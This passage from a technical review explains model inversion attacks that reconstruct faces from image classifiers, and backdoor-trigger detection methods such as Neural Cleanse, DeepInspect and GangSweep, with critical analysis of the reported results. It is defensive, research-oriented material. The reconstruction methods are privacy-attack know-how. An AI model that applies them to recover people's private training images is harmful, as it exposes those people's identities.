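The middle column is the important control. Without guidance from the target classifier, a generator makes realistic faces, but not of the right people, so the identity in the last column must come from the classifier. However, the evaluator was based on face.evoLVe, which may make the result in the bottom row look better than it is.

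The public images don't have to show the same classes. In another test, the target was trained on the digits 5 to 9, and the public data contained only 0 to 4. Zhang and colleagues supplemented the public data by blending digits. The latent search reached 80%, compared with 40% for the pixel search. Presumably the strokes of the lower digits helped draw the higher ones.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that, under their definitions, a model leaks more when the private features are more useful for its predictions. Fredrikson and colleagues had found the opposite: they recovered the clearest faces from the least accurate model. This was probably because their pixel search failed on the better networks, even though those networks still held the information.

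### Should the generator learn from the target?

In 2021, Chen, Kahla and colleagues used the target classifier to help train the GAN, a method usually called KED-MI. According to the summary by Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) in *Plug & Play Attacks*, the GAN is trained with the target's confidence scores as labels. The search then fits a mean and a spread of latent vectors for each class, so it can return a range of images instead of one. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022) also aimed for diverse images of each class in *Variational Model Inversion Attacks* (VMI).

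KED-MI needs a new GAN for every target. Struppek and colleagues kept the generator independent of the target, so one StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ, a public collection of face photographs, could be used against many face classifiers. They also dropped the discriminator's realism term, because it pulls results towards the public photographs and away from the private ones. Restoring it lowered the evaluator's accuracy from 93.95% to 79.43%.

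PPA also addresses a vanishing gradient. Like the non-saturating GAN loss, −log *C*<sub>*k*</sub> is almost flat once the classifier's confidence in class *k* is high. A face classifier often reaches high confidence long before the image resembles the right person, and the search then stalls with many features of its random starting face. PPA uses a loss that stays steep at high confidence. Replacing that loss with −log *C*<sub>*k*</sub> reduced accuracy to 76.02%.

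Struppek and colleagues also found that random cropping or resizing tends to remove the high scores of misleading results but not those of good likenesses. Without a final selection based on this difference, accuracy was 80.46%.

On FaceScrub, another collection of celebrity faces, PPA reached 88.46%, VMI 61.63%, the method of Zhang and colleagues 13.11% and KED-MI 5.72%. Struppek and colleagues suspected that when the public and private photographs differ in style, fitting the GAN to one target encourages images that merely fool that target. But the two weakest methods also used simpler GANs, which may partly explain their low scores. VMI used the same StyleGAN2 as PPA, so the 27-point gap between them is better evidence that PPA's search is superior.

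### What the evaluator measures

The evaluator in these experiments is a second classifier trained on the same people in the private data as the target. Zhang and colleagues chose a separate network because a reconstruction may contain meaningless features that happen to suit the target. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* that a second network isn't enough to guard against this.

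Researchers showed Gemini 2.0, a language model that accepts images, each reconstruction next to four real photographs of the intended person and asked whether they matched. They tested 27 combinations of attack, target and data, some of which are in the table. One of the attacks listed, IF-GMI, searches a generator's intermediate layers as well as its latent vectors. MetFaces is a collection of faces from works of art.

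| Attack | Private data | Generator's training data | Evaluator's accuracy | Matches according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 91.39% | 28.37% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 95.85% | 34.46% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | MetFaces | 72.50% | 1.56% |
| KED-MI | CelebA | CelebA, other people | 79.27% | 66.73% |
| KED-MI | CelebA | FFHQ | 52.20% | 37.67% |

For PPA, the evaluator accepted 94.58% of the images that Gemini accepted and 90.09% of those Gemini rejected. Acceptance by the evaluator is therefore almost no evidence that Gemini would match an image to the right person.

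Ho and colleagues then tested whether the evaluator was accepting images indiscriminately. They gave it ordinary photographs of strangers, each paired with a random name from the private data. It accepted 0.94% of these pairings, compared with 89.04% of the reconstructions that Gemini had rejected. So the reconstructions do contain something specific to the intended class, but it isn't a likeness that Gemini can recognise. Two classifiers trained to tell the same people apart probably learn some of the same invisible cues, and a search that exploits these cues in one can fool the other. The generator filters out static but evidently lets many subtler patterns through.

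Gemini makes mistakes too. On real photographs, it matched 93.84% of pairs that showed the same person and 4.41% of pairs that didn't. If those rates held for reconstructions, PPA's true success rate would be

(28.37 − 4.41) / (93.84 − 4.41) ≈ 27%

The rates may be too low, because Gemini could reject a good likeness for looking synthetic or painted. Still, the 1.56% rate for MetFaces is below the rate at which Gemini wrongly matches strangers, so there is no evidence that the MetFaces attack recovered anyone's identity.

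The choice of evaluator can also hide leakage. Smith and colleagues scored the same reconstructions with an ordinary evaluator and with one trained to resist adversarial examples. For a classifier with no defence, the success rate was 82.3% with the ordinary evaluator and 46.3% with the other. For a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples, the rate was 43.0% with the ordinary evaluator and 90.1% with the other. They treat neither evaluator as correct. A success rate therefore means little unless the evaluator is known, and changing the evaluator can reverse a comparison between two classifiers.

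### A training photograph, an average or a guess?

A reconstruction can be a good likeness of a person without resembling any training photograph. Struppek and colleagues think their generator probably can't produce anything close to one, because it always draws a background and the private photographs have none. The reconstruction isn't a plain average of the person's photographs either. A classifier needs to learn only what separates one person from the others and may ignore the rest of the face, so the generator has to fill in whatever is missing.

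Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) tested how far this filling-in can go in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*. They deleted 97.8% of the pixels from the training photographs before training a classifier. It still recognised 91.0% of test images, and PPA's reconstructions still passed the evaluator 59.2% of the time. An ordinary classifier of similar accuracy, whose training they had stopped early, gave 63.4%. Torp and colleagues describe this as reconstructing data that the classifier never saw. Another way to put it is that the remaining 2.2% of the pixels carried enough information to steer the generator, which then invented the others. (Their evaluator is of the kind that Ho and colleagues criticise, so the true number of likenesses may be much lower for both classifiers.)

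Torp and colleagues also trained a classifier on photographs with randomly shuffled names. It memorised 99.6% of the training labels but recognised only 0.1% of test images. Inversion failed badly on this classifier, producing faces at a distance of 1.249 from the closest training photograph of the class, compared with 0.768 for a normal classifier, as measured by a separate facial similarity network. The researchers conclude that memorisation doesn't cause this kind of leakage. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that the attack recovers features that a class shares, since a class of random strangers has no common face. A different attack might still extract the memorised photographs.

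A successful reconstruction is best understood as the generator's version of a typical member of the class. This is enough to harm someone's privacy, since a stranger could recognise them from the image. It is weaker evidence about details such as glasses, which may come from the private photographs or from the generator's tendency to add glasses to similar faces.

### What the generator cannot draw

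Missing modes limit what inversion can recover. Suppose a generator has collapsed to producing only plain sevens, but the private dataset contains only barred ones. GAN inversion of a barred seven would leave an obvious error where the bar should be. Model inversion would probably return a plain seven that the classifier accepts with high confidence, and the attacker would have no barred seven to compare it with. In a similar example from Struppek and colleagues, three very different reconstructions of the same person's face each scored close to 1.0, although all were wrong.

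In the extreme case, every latent vector produces images that look the same to the target, which then can't indicate which vector is best. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues rewarded the generator during training for a large value of

E[‖*F*(*G*(*z*<sub>1</sub>)) − *F*(*G*(*z*<sub>2</sub>))‖ / ‖*z*<sub>1</sub> − *z*<sub>2</sub>‖]

Here *F* gives the target's internal representation of an image, so the generator is rewarded when different latent vectors produce images that the target represents differently. This reward also ties the generator to one target, so Zhang and colleagues left it out when they wanted to use the same GAN against several classifiers.

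PPA did worse on real faces when its generator was trained on MetFaces, a dataset of faces from art, than when it was trained on FFHQ photographs. It reached 73% to 80% on FaceScrub, down from at least 92% with FFHQ, and 31% to 40% on CelebA, down from at least 73%. It captured characteristic features of some people but failed for others, which Struppek and colleagues attributed to a lack of variety in MetFaces. But art also differs from photographs in style, and the comparison can't separate the two causes.

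Variety alone isn't enough, though. In tests by Ho and colleagues, KED-MI's match rate fell from 66.73% to 37.67% when the public photographs came from FFHQ instead of CelebA itself. Zhang and colleagues also found that the kind of public data mattered more than the amount. Using photographs of a tenth as many people lowered the match rate by 6 or 7 percentage points. Switching to a different collection, in which more people wore sunglasses, lowered it by 21 to 30 points, and aligning and cropping the faces recovered about half or more of that loss.

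IF-GMI searches a generator's intermediate layers, which lets the generator produce images that it could not produce from any latent vector. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) discusses the same idea for the related problem of recovering data from the updates that participants share when they train a model together. It notes that the approach tolerates more mismatch between the GAN and the private data but still needs a GAN suited to that data.

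Diffusion models, which produce more varied outputs than GANs, are another possible prior. *DiffMI* (2025) searches the latent codes of a diffusion model without retraining the model for each target. It reports better results than earlier methods that avoid such retraining, and comes close to methods that require it. It attacks systems that turn faces into lists of numbers and compare the lists, rather than classifiers with a fixed set of people, so its results aren't directly comparable with PPA's.

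### Do defences work?

An attacker who can only query a classifier relies on small changes in its outputs. Fredrikson and colleagues found that rounding confidence scores to the nearest 0.05 made their reconstructions unrecognisable. Later attacks need less information. *Robust Privacy* (2026) cites one that uses only the predicted labels and works by checking when small changes to an image alter them. The paper proposes a defence that keeps the prediction constant in a neighbourhood around each query. Defences of this kind don't help once the attacker has the classifier's parameters.

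The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) calls differentially private training the dominant way to protect a model during training. It adds noise to the updates so that no single record has much influence, which often makes the model less accurate. Zhang and colleagues attacked MNIST classifiers trained this way and still recovered more than public data alone would give, even under very strict privacy settings, because the noise doesn't hide what all images of a class have in common.

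Other defences try to make the classifier store less information about its inputs. Torp and colleagues measured this information with a standard statistic and found that several effective defences hardly reduced it. For three of them, how well the classifier withstood adversarial examples closely predicted the attack's success rate, with an *R*² of about 0.95. They argue that these defences push the classifier towards cues that predict the label but are invisible to people, so an image built from those cues doesn't look like anyone. When they deliberately trained classifiers to rely on these cues, the attack's success rate fell from 84% to 6.5%, but the classifiers became easier to fool.

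Smith and colleagues then showed that some defences had mostly defeated one version of the attack. They changed only the loss and the step size of the search, keeping the same generator and classifiers, and the success rate against a defence called NegLS rose from 10.5% to 69.2%. Some of that rise may be false positives of the kind Ho and colleagues found. But at least part of it is probably real, because the reconstructions also moved much closer to the private photographs on the separate measure of facial similarity, from 1.217 to 0.796. The two papers are compatible, because a published success rate can include false likenesses even when the attack missed real ones that a better search would find.

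### From faces to triggers

One of these defences, *Trap-MID* (2024), is itself a backdoor. It plants triggers in the classifier as decoys, so that the search can raise its score by moving towards a trigger instead of the private person. In its tests, variants of the defence kept the success rates of KED-MI and Zhang and colleagues' method below 10%, but a stronger attack still reached about 40%. Smith and colleagues' altered search raised PPA's success rate against Trap-MID from 40.1% to 87.3%. A planted trigger can apparently attract a search through a generator, but whether it does depends on the trigger and the search.

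A generator trained on clean digits is poorly suited to reconstructing the white square that makes a digit classifier output 8. If it has learned that the bottom right corner is always dark, it keeps that corner dark for every latent vector, so the rows of *J* for those pixels are zero. Multiplying by *J*<sup>T</sup> then removes the classifier's gradient at those pixels, however large it is. The search returns a handwritten 8, as it would for a clean classifier. A realism term would make the square even harder to recover, because a discriminator trained on clean digits should reject any image that contains it.

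A face generator works well for model inversion because it restricts the search to faces, and the private images are faces. This restriction helps with finding a trigger only if the trigger resembles something in the generator's training data. A pair of sunglasses might, but the inspector would then struggle to tell the trigger from an ordinary feature of the target class. Searching over pixels removes the restriction and can produce the white square, but also static that the classifier labels as an 8. DeepInspect, which works without any clean data, uses model inversion to produce substitutes for the missing clean images, not to find the trigger.

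## How can a generator find a trigger that nobody has seen?

An inspector has no example triggers to train a discriminator on. The published methods therefore keep the generator but replace the discriminator with the suspect classifier, whose parameters are frozen. This turns the adversarial game into an ordinary search for small patterns that change the classifier's labels. The methods differ mainly in how the generator helps with that search.

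### The missing examples

In *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) point out that GANs and most other generative models need samples of what they imitate, but even the attacker cannot sample from the full set of triggers that work on a given classifier. She knows the pattern she planted, but training may have made the classifier respond to other patterns too.

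To test this, they planted a single three-by-three-pixel trigger in a classifier for CIFAR-10 photographs and searched for it many times from different random starting points. The searches found different patterns, which together formed a continuous region of the space of possible triggers. Many of these patterns had a higher attack success rate than the planted one. In another classifier, where the trigger was a black-and-white checkerboard, the inverted checkerboard also worked, as did some patterns between the two. A backdoored classifier can therefore have many working triggers besides the one the attacker planted.

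The inspector can still test candidate patterns on her clean images. Qiao and colleagues treat this test as a function that takes a pattern and returns a score between 0 and 1. The success rate itself is no use for gradient descent, because it counts images, and a slight change to the pattern usually leaves the count unchanged. They therefore use the classifier's confidence in the target class, which changes smoothly. (Their own method, MESA, uses this score to train several generators, with an extra reward for variety.)

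### One player instead of two

Write *f* for the suspect classifier, *t* for the class under suspicion and *x* for a clean image. In its simplest form, the generator's task is to minimise

E<sub>*x*, *z*</sub>[−log *f*<sub>*t*</sub>(*x* + *G*(*z*))] + λ E<sub>*z*</sub>[size of *G*(*z*)]

where *f*<sub>*t*</sub> is the classifier's confidence in class *t*. The first term is small when the pattern *G*(*z*) turns most images into class *t*. The second keeps the pattern small, and λ sets the balance. In each training step, the generator makes a batch of patterns, the inspector adds them to clean images, and the classifier scores the results. Backpropagation carries the gradient back through the classifier to the pattern and then to the generator, and only the generator's parameters change.

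In the original 2014 GAN, the generator is trained to minimise a value that the discriminator is trained to maximise. Here, only the generator is trained. The classifier's parameters are constants, so the loss is a fixed function of the generator's parameters, as in ordinary classifier training, where the loss is a fixed function of the parameters being trained.

The theorem about matching the data no longer applies, because the formula contains no distribution of real triggers to match. As with any fixed discriminator, a generator that outputs the single best pattern for every latent vector does as well as any generator can. An inspector could find the same pattern by adjusting the pixels directly. A generator is therefore worth training only if it brings some other benefit, such as speed, variety or patterns adapted to each image.

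### Searching for the smallest pattern

Neural Cleanse, the method of Wang and colleagues, adjusts the pixels directly and is the baseline for both methods that use generators. It looks for a pattern Δ and a mask *m*, which contains a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The marked image is

*x*′ = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · Δ

The pattern replaces a pixel completely where the mask is 1 and leaves it unchanged where the mask is 0. For each class, gradient descent minimises the classification loss for that class plus λ times the sum of the mask's values. The method adjusts λ during optimisation so that the classifier assigns more than 99% of the clean images to that class.

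Such a mask exists for every class, even in a clean classifier, because changing enough pixels can turn any digit into any other. An unusually small mask reveals the backdoor. Suppose it takes 10 points of evidence to turn a digit into a 4 or an 8. An ordinary pixel contributes at most 0.2 points, but the backdoor makes each pixel of the white square contribute 2 points towards 8. The smallest mask for 4 then covers at least 50 pixels, while the smallest mask for 8 covers only 5. The search therefore recovers only part of the planted square, which has 16 pixels.

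The remaining step is to decide when a mask is abnormally small. Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation, or MAD, which is the median distance of the values from their own median. Suppose the ten digit classes have masks of sizes 12, 58, 62, 65, 70, 71, 74, 80, 85 and 90, where 12 belongs to the class 8. The median is 70.5 and the MAD is 9. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data, which gives 13.3. The anomaly index of class 8 is then

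(70.5 − 12) / 13.3 ≈ 4.4

The method flags any class whose mask is smaller than the median and whose index is above 2. The next smallest mask has an index of 0.9. If the index used the ordinary mean and standard deviation, class 8 would score only 2.7, because its tiny mask increases the standard deviation.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored classifiers and their clean counterparts. The index was above 3 for every backdoored classifier and below 2 for every clean one. In a backdoored face classifier with 1,283 classes, the method also flagged 23 classes that were not the backdoor's target, about as many as chance would produce if mask sizes were normally distributed.

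On the digit classifier, the recovered mask had a total of 12.00, compared with 16 for the planted square, and appeared in the same place. The match was much worse for two face classifiers with backdoors made by the Trojan Attack, which designs its trigger to strongly activate chosen neurons. Their recovered masks were in the wrong place and less than a sixth of the size of the planted triggers, but worked just as well.

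The search is also slow when there are many classes, because it starts again for each one. On the face classifier, it took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283 classes. Wang and colleagues estimated that a full search of the Trojan Attack models would take up to 17 days. They reduced the 5.2 hours to 1.3 by stopping every search early, then finishing the search only for the most suspicious classes and a random sample of the others.

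### One generator for all classes

In *DeepInspect*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2019) use a generator to search all classes at once. They also drop the assumption that the inspector has clean images. Their method has three stages.

First, model inversion produces substitute images for every class by adjusting pixels until the classifier assigns the image to that class with high confidence. On deep face classifiers, this kind of search has produced meaningless patterns, so the substitutes may look nothing like real photographs. The generator can still use them as long as the classifier assigns each one to a known class.

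Next, Chen and colleagues train a conditional generator *G*(*z*, *t*), which takes a latent vector and a class and outputs a pattern to add to an image. Training picks the class at random each time, so one network learns candidate triggers for all of them. Its loss has three parts:

*L*<sub>trigger</sub> = E[−log *f*<sub>*t*</sub>(*x* + *G*(*z*, *t*))]
*L*<sub>GAN</sub> = E[(*D*<sub>prob</sub>(*x* + *G*(*z*, *t*)) − 1)²]
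*L*<sub>pert</sub> = E[max(0, ‖*G*(*z*, *t*)‖<sub>1</sub> − threshold)]

*L*<sub>trigger</sub> is low when a pattern moves images into class *t*. *L*<sub>GAN</sub> is meant to make the marked images indistinguishable from unmarked ones. *L*<sub>pert</sub> penalises a pattern only when the sum of its absolute pixel values exceeds a threshold that the inspector chooses. The total loss is a weighted sum of these three terms, with weights that give the patterns an attack success rate of at least 95%.

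Chen and colleagues found that training a generator to output every pixel of a large image took too much computation and was too unstable. So they first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and restores them, on the inverted images. The generator then outputs a compressed pattern, and the autoencoder's second half expands it.

The last stage looks for a class with an abnormally small pattern. Its test resembles the one in Neural Cleanse and has the same cutoff of 2, but it computes the spread only from classes below the median, because only small patterns are suspicious. In the example with ten masks, this changes the score of class 8 from 4.4 to 4.6.

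### How well did DeepInspect work?

Chen and colleagues tested five backdoored classifiers. One classified digits, another classified German traffic signs from the GTSRB dataset, and the third was a ResNet-18 with 1,000 classes. The last two recognised faces and had Trojan Attack backdoors. All five scored above the cutoff, and all their clean counterparts scored below it.

They also used the generator to repair the classifier. They put the generator's patterns on 15% of the inverted images, kept the original labels, and trained the classifier on the result for ten more passes. This teaches the classifier to ignore the patterns. The last two columns show how often the attacker's own trigger worked before and after the repair.

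| Classifier | Classes | Score (cutoff 2) | Trigger works before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10 | 3.59 | 100.0% | 7.4% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 3.15 | 98.9% | 8.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 1,000 | 3.82 | 98.3% | 9.4% |
| Faces, square trigger | 2,622 | 6.91 | 99.9% | 9.7% |
| Faces, watermark trigger | 2,622 | 6.68 | 97.4% | 8.9% |

Accuracy on clean images changed by less than one percentage point in every case except the traffic signs, where it rose by one. The repair is better evidence than the scores that the generator had found something related to the real trigger, because the attacker's pattern mostly stopped working after training on the generator's patterns. But Chen and colleagues report no control in which they trained on the inverted images without the patterns, so some of the drop in attack success may come from the extra training alone. The attack still succeeded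 7% to 10% of the time. For digits, that could be close to what a clean classifier would show if the count includes images already in the target class. With 1,000 classes, 9.4% is far above chance, so part of the backdoor survived.

Five detections out of five is also a small sample. A method that missed 45% of backdoors would still detect five in a row about 5% of the time. Chen and colleagues ran each detection ten times, but this only measures how much the search varies on a single classifier. In *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), including members of the same team, tested a different method on TrojAI, a public collection of classifiers. It scored 0.93, where 1 means that every backdoored classifier ranks above every clean one and 0.5 is guessing.

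Two further experiments compared DeepInspect with Neural Cleanse on harder attacks. The first used square triggers of different sizes on traffic signs. DeepInspect detected all of them, while Neural Cleanse missed the squares of 2 by 2, 12 by 12 and 16 by 16 pixels. In the second, one trigger made the model assign each digit to a random class from a set of targets. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor with three, five and seven targets, while DeepInspect missed it only with seven. That failure is unsurprising because, with seven of the ten classes infected, most of the patterns are small and the median itself comes from an infected class.

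But these comparisons put Neural Cleanse at a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues ran it on their inverted images instead of the clean images it was designed for. When both methods had clean data, they performed about equally well. The experiments therefore support using DeepInspect when no clean images are available, but they don't show that a generator finds triggers better in general.

The evidence for DeepInspect's speed is clearer. Neural Cleanse was 1.7 times faster on digits and 1.2 times faster on traffic signs, which have few classes to search. DeepInspect was 5.3 times faster on the ResNet-18 and 9.7 times faster on the face classifiers, because one generator replaced a thousand or more separate searches. Some of this advantage would disappear if the comparison used the full version of Neural Cleanse, which stops searches early and so ran about four times faster on a face classifier.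 One drawback of DeepInspect, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that its running time "increases significantly for large models".

### A real-or-fake loss without a real-or-fake output

The part of DeepInspect that most resembles a GAN is also the hardest to interpret. Its discriminator, *D*, is the suspect classifier, which has an output for each class but none for "real" and was never trained to tell original images from marked ones. Chen and colleagues don't define *D*<sub>prob</sub> precisely enough for a reader to tell what the loss measures.

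If *L*<sub>GAN</sub> used the confidence in class *t*, it would equal (1 − *f*<sub>*t*</sub>)². This falls whenever *L*<sub>trigger</sub> falls, so both losses would push the generator toward the same goal. *L*<sub>GAN</sub> would also add little when the generator most needs guidance. At a confidence of 0.01, the slope of −log *f*<sub>*t*</sub> with respect to the confidence has a magnitude of 100, while the slope of (1 − *f*<sub>*t*</sub>)² has a magnitude of about 2.

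It could also be the confidence in whichever class scores highest. The loss would then favor any confident label, including the image's original one, until *L*<sub>trigger</sub> made class *t* score highest. Or the loss could compare every output with 1. The outputs add up to 1, so they can't all reach it, and the loss would be lowest when they are all equal, which would work against *L*<sub>trigger</sub>.

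None of these versions tests whether the marked image looks real, because a high confidence score is weak evidence of that. The confidence in class *t* seems the most natural reading. On that reading, DeepInspect does much the same as Neural Cleanse, because both look for small patterns that make the classifier predict class *t*. The generator changes the search method, but "adversarial" describes the attack on the classifier better than the training.

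### Can a generator learn through a black box?

Chen and colleagues call DeepInspect a black-box method and suggest that a third party could offer it as a service with only API access to the classifier. They argue that recovering the trigger needs no information about the model's internals, only confidence scores. But training the generator by backpropagation requires

∂*L*/∂θ = (∂*L*/∂*x*′) · (∂*x*′/∂θ)

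where θ stands for the generator's parameters and *x*′ for the marked image. The inspector can calculate the second factor, because the generator is hers. The first factor describes how the loss changes with each pixel of the marked image, and calculating it exactly requires the classifier's weights.

Guo, Li and Liu raise this objection in *AEVA* (2021) and conclude that DeepInspect is not strictly black-box. They credit Dong and others with the same observation. *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (2023) likewise counts a method as black-box only if it uses the network's outputs and not its gradients, weights or hidden layers. Zhang and colleagues still called DeepInspect black-box in 2022.

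An inspector could estimate the missing factor by raising each pixel value slightly in turn, querying the classifier each time and noting the change in the loss. That takes 784 extra queries for one MNIST image and 150,528 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, and she would have to repeat it throughout training. Changing many pixels at once in random directions takes fewer queries but gives a noisier gradient. The DeepInspect paper neither describes such a procedure nor gives query counts, so its running times are probably those of ordinary backpropagation.

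The problem is harder if the classifier returns only a label, because a slight change to an image usually leaves the label the same unless the image is close to the boundary between two classes. Guo and colleagues therefore designed their method, AEVA, to estimate a perturbation that moves images into a given class, rather than to recover the trigger itself. AEVA penalises the sum of the perturbation's absolute values. In a backdoored classifier, the perturbation tends to concentrate on the few pixels where the trigger was.

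The sign is unreliable for a single image. On a backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier, about 47% of the peaks for the infected class were within the range for clean classes, so AEVA takes the highest peak over several images. It classified at least 86.7% of models correctly across the tasks tested. *DeBackdoor* also avoids gradients. It starts from broad templates of possible attacks and searches for a trigger using only the classifier's outputs, guided by a smoothed version of the attack success rate.

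This dispute matters little to someone who has downloaded a classifier, because she has the parameters and can run DeepInspect as published. Someone who can only query the classifier would have to add a method for estimating gradients and be able to make enough queries for it to work.

### Masks that depend on the image

In *GangSweep*, Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2020) use a generator that takes a clean image *x* instead of a latent vector and outputs a pattern for that image, *G*(*x*), which they call a perturbation mask. The same image always gives the same mask. They train a separate generator for each suspected class, using a small set of clean, labelled images.

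If class 0 has no backdoor, the easiest way to turn a 2 into a 0 may be quite different from the easiest way to turn a 6 into a 0, so the masks should vary. If it has a backdoor, the same trigger works on both digits. On a digit classifier with a trigger in the bottom right corner and target class 8, the masks for turning a 2 and a 6 into an 8 were nearly identical and resembled the trigger. The masks for class 0 differed from each other and looked much more random.

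The generator minimises

*L* = E[‖*G*(*x*)‖<sub>2</sub>] + α · max(max<sub>*i*≠*t*</sub> *f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x* + *G*(*x*)) − *f*<sub>*t*</sub>(*x* + *G*(*x*)), 0)

The first term measures the size of the mask as the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The second measures how far the score for class *t* falls below the highest score among the other classes. If the target is 8 and the classifier gives a marked image 0.7 for 3 and 0.2 for 8, the second term is 0.5. Once 8 has the highest score, this term is zero, and the only way left to reduce the loss is to shrink the mask. The weight α starts at 2, then switches to ½ whenever the size term is larger than the second term and back to 2 whenever it is smaller.

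This loss has no term for telling real images from fake ones, and training changes only the generator. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless attribute the results to GANs' ability to learn an unknown distribution. Their evidence includes a comparison with three standard ways of making adversarial examples. On a backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier, those methods produced scattered noise that differed between two photographs of cars, while the generator produced similar masks that resembled the planted white square. But the standard methods work on one image at a time, whereas training a generator on many images favors masks that work on all of them. Neural Cleanse also fits one pattern to many images, and it recovered something close to the square without a generator when there was only one square.

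### From masks to a verdict

GangSweep judges the masks by three measurements. One is persistence, the share of images that change to class *t* when they carry a mask made for another image of the same original class. A real trigger should transfer between images in this way. If no class has a persistence above 90%, GangSweep declares the classifier clean.

The other two use the logits φ(*x*), the classifier's outputs before it scales them into confidence scores:

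shift variance *V* = var(φ(*x*′) − φ(*x*))
shift distance *D* = max φ(*x*′) − max φ(*x*)

*V* should be low for a real trigger, because the trigger changes the logits similarly on every image. *D* should be high, because a trigger usually makes the classifier more certain of the target class than it was of the original one, while an ordinary mask barely moves the image across the decision boundary. GangSweep uses the median and the MAD to measure how unusual a class is on each quantity, then averages the two scores into an anomaly index with a threshold of 2.

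The combined index, which averages the scores for shift distance and variance, seems to depend almost entirely on distance. For a traffic-sign classifier with two triggers, the target class scored 7.47 on distance and 3.63 on the combined index, so by the paper's formula it scored about −0.2 on variance. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with four triggers, the scores were 4.37 and 2.27, which leaves about 0.2 for variance. In both cases, adding variance brought a clear detection closer to the threshold. Adding variance helped on ten classes from ImageNet, where distance alone flagged an innocent class as well as the target and the combined index flagged only the target. With four triggers, persistence alone was less discriminating and flagged three innocent classes.

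### Larger, fainter and multiple triggers

Zhu and colleagues tested GangSweep on five datasets and three kinds of attack, and report that it detected every backdoored classifier and cleared every clean one. The chart of these results labels only four datasets, omitting the faces. They also varied the trigger, a Firefox logo, on traffic-sign classifiers. The table gives each method's anomaly index, with a threshold of 2 for both.

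| Trigger | GangSweep | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 pixels | 8.66 | 2.56 |
| 8 × 8 | 5.91 | 2.21 |
| 12 × 12 | 8.47 | 1.8 (missed) |
| 16 × 16 | 2.55 | 1.6 (missed) |
| Whole image, transparency 0.1 | 8.47 | 5.47 |
| Whole image, 0.2 | 6.75 | 3.06 (also flagged an innocent class) |
| Whole image, 0.4 | 3.35 | 1.8 (missed) |
| Whole image, 0.6 | 2.10 | 1.6 (missed) |

Neural Cleanse should do worse as triggers grow, because it looks for an unusually small mask, and a logo of 16 by 16 pixels covers a quarter of a traffic-sign image. Chen and colleagues also found that it missed triggers of 12 by 12 and 16 by 16 pixels on the same dataset, so this weakness is fairly well established, although both results come from teams with a competing method. GangSweep doesn't rely on mask size and does better, but its scores for the largest and faintest logos are close to the threshold. Each row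 covers only one classifier, so it is hard to know whether a second classifier with the same logo would score 2.10 or 1.90.

Attackers can also plant several triggers. When Zhu and colleagues put one trigger in each bottom corner of CIFAR-10 images, GangSweep's mask showed both, and Neural Cleanse found only the one on the right. When each poisoned image carried one of the two, chosen at random, GangSweep again showed both, but Neural Cleanse produced a mask away from either trigger. With four triggers, one in each corner, GangSweep narrowly detected the backdoor, with an index of 2.27.

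Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that Neural Cleanse stops at the first pattern that works, while the generator learns the whole region around the target class. The penalty on size may be a simpler explanation. GangSweep penalises a pattern's Euclidean length, while Neural Cleanse penalises the sum of its brightness. Suppose the classifier outputs the target class when the total brightness added to either or both corners reaches 16. Sixteen pixels at full brightness in one corner have a length of √16 = 4, while 32 pixels at half brightness, shared between the corners, have a length of √8 ≈ 2.8. GangSweep's penalty favours using both triggers at once, whereas the sum is 16 either way. A real classifier may not add up brightness like this, but a pixel search with GangSweep's penalty would have shown whether the generator was responsible, and Zhu and colleagues don't report one.

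### Repair and running time

To remove the backdoor, Zhu and colleagues put the generator's masks on clean images, labeled the images correctly and trained the classifier for three more passes. The next table shows how often the attacker's trigger worked and the classifier's accuracy on clean images.

| Dataset | Trigger before | Trigger after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
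| MNIST | 99.8% | 0.24% | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| Traffic signs | 98.9% | 0.15% | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.0% | 0.44% | 82.5% | 91.4% |
| Faces | 97.1% | 5.60% | 70.8% | 80.6% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 76.8% | 9.60% | 96.1% | 98.0% |

Most of these success rates are much lower than DeepInspect's, but GangSweep had real clean images to train on. Chen and colleagues say that clean images would have lowered DeepInspect's rate to about 3%.

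The accuracy figures are suspicious. The repaired CIFAR-10 classifier scored 91.4%, well above the 83.5% of a classifier trained on clean data from the start, and the repaired face classifier scored 6.6 points higher than its clean counterpart. Three passes over a small set of images shouldn't improve a classifier that much. The images used for repair were probably also among those used to measure accuracy. For faces, the paper gives the same number, 2,622, for both sets. The finding that the triggers stopped working may still hold, but the repair probably improved accuracy less than the table suggests.

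On the same multi-trigger attacks, repair with GangSweep's masks reduced the attacks' success rate to below 1%, while repair with Neural Cleanse's masks left much of the backdoor in place. The difference was largest when Zhu and colleagues flipped some images horizontally, which moves the trigger to the other corner. After repair, the attack success rate was 0.60% with GangSweep and 74.9% with Neural Cleanse. This is good evidence that recovering only one of several working patterns can leave a classifier unsafe.

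GangSweep took 913 seconds to check a CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with 653 for Neural Cleanse, but it was 8.3 times faster than Neural Cleanse on the face classifier. GangSweep trains a new generator for each class, whereas DeepInspect uses one for all classes, so sharing a generator can't explain GangSweep's speed. Zhu and colleagues say that fewer than 15 passes through the images are enough because the masks don't need fine detail.

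### Backdoors without a trigger

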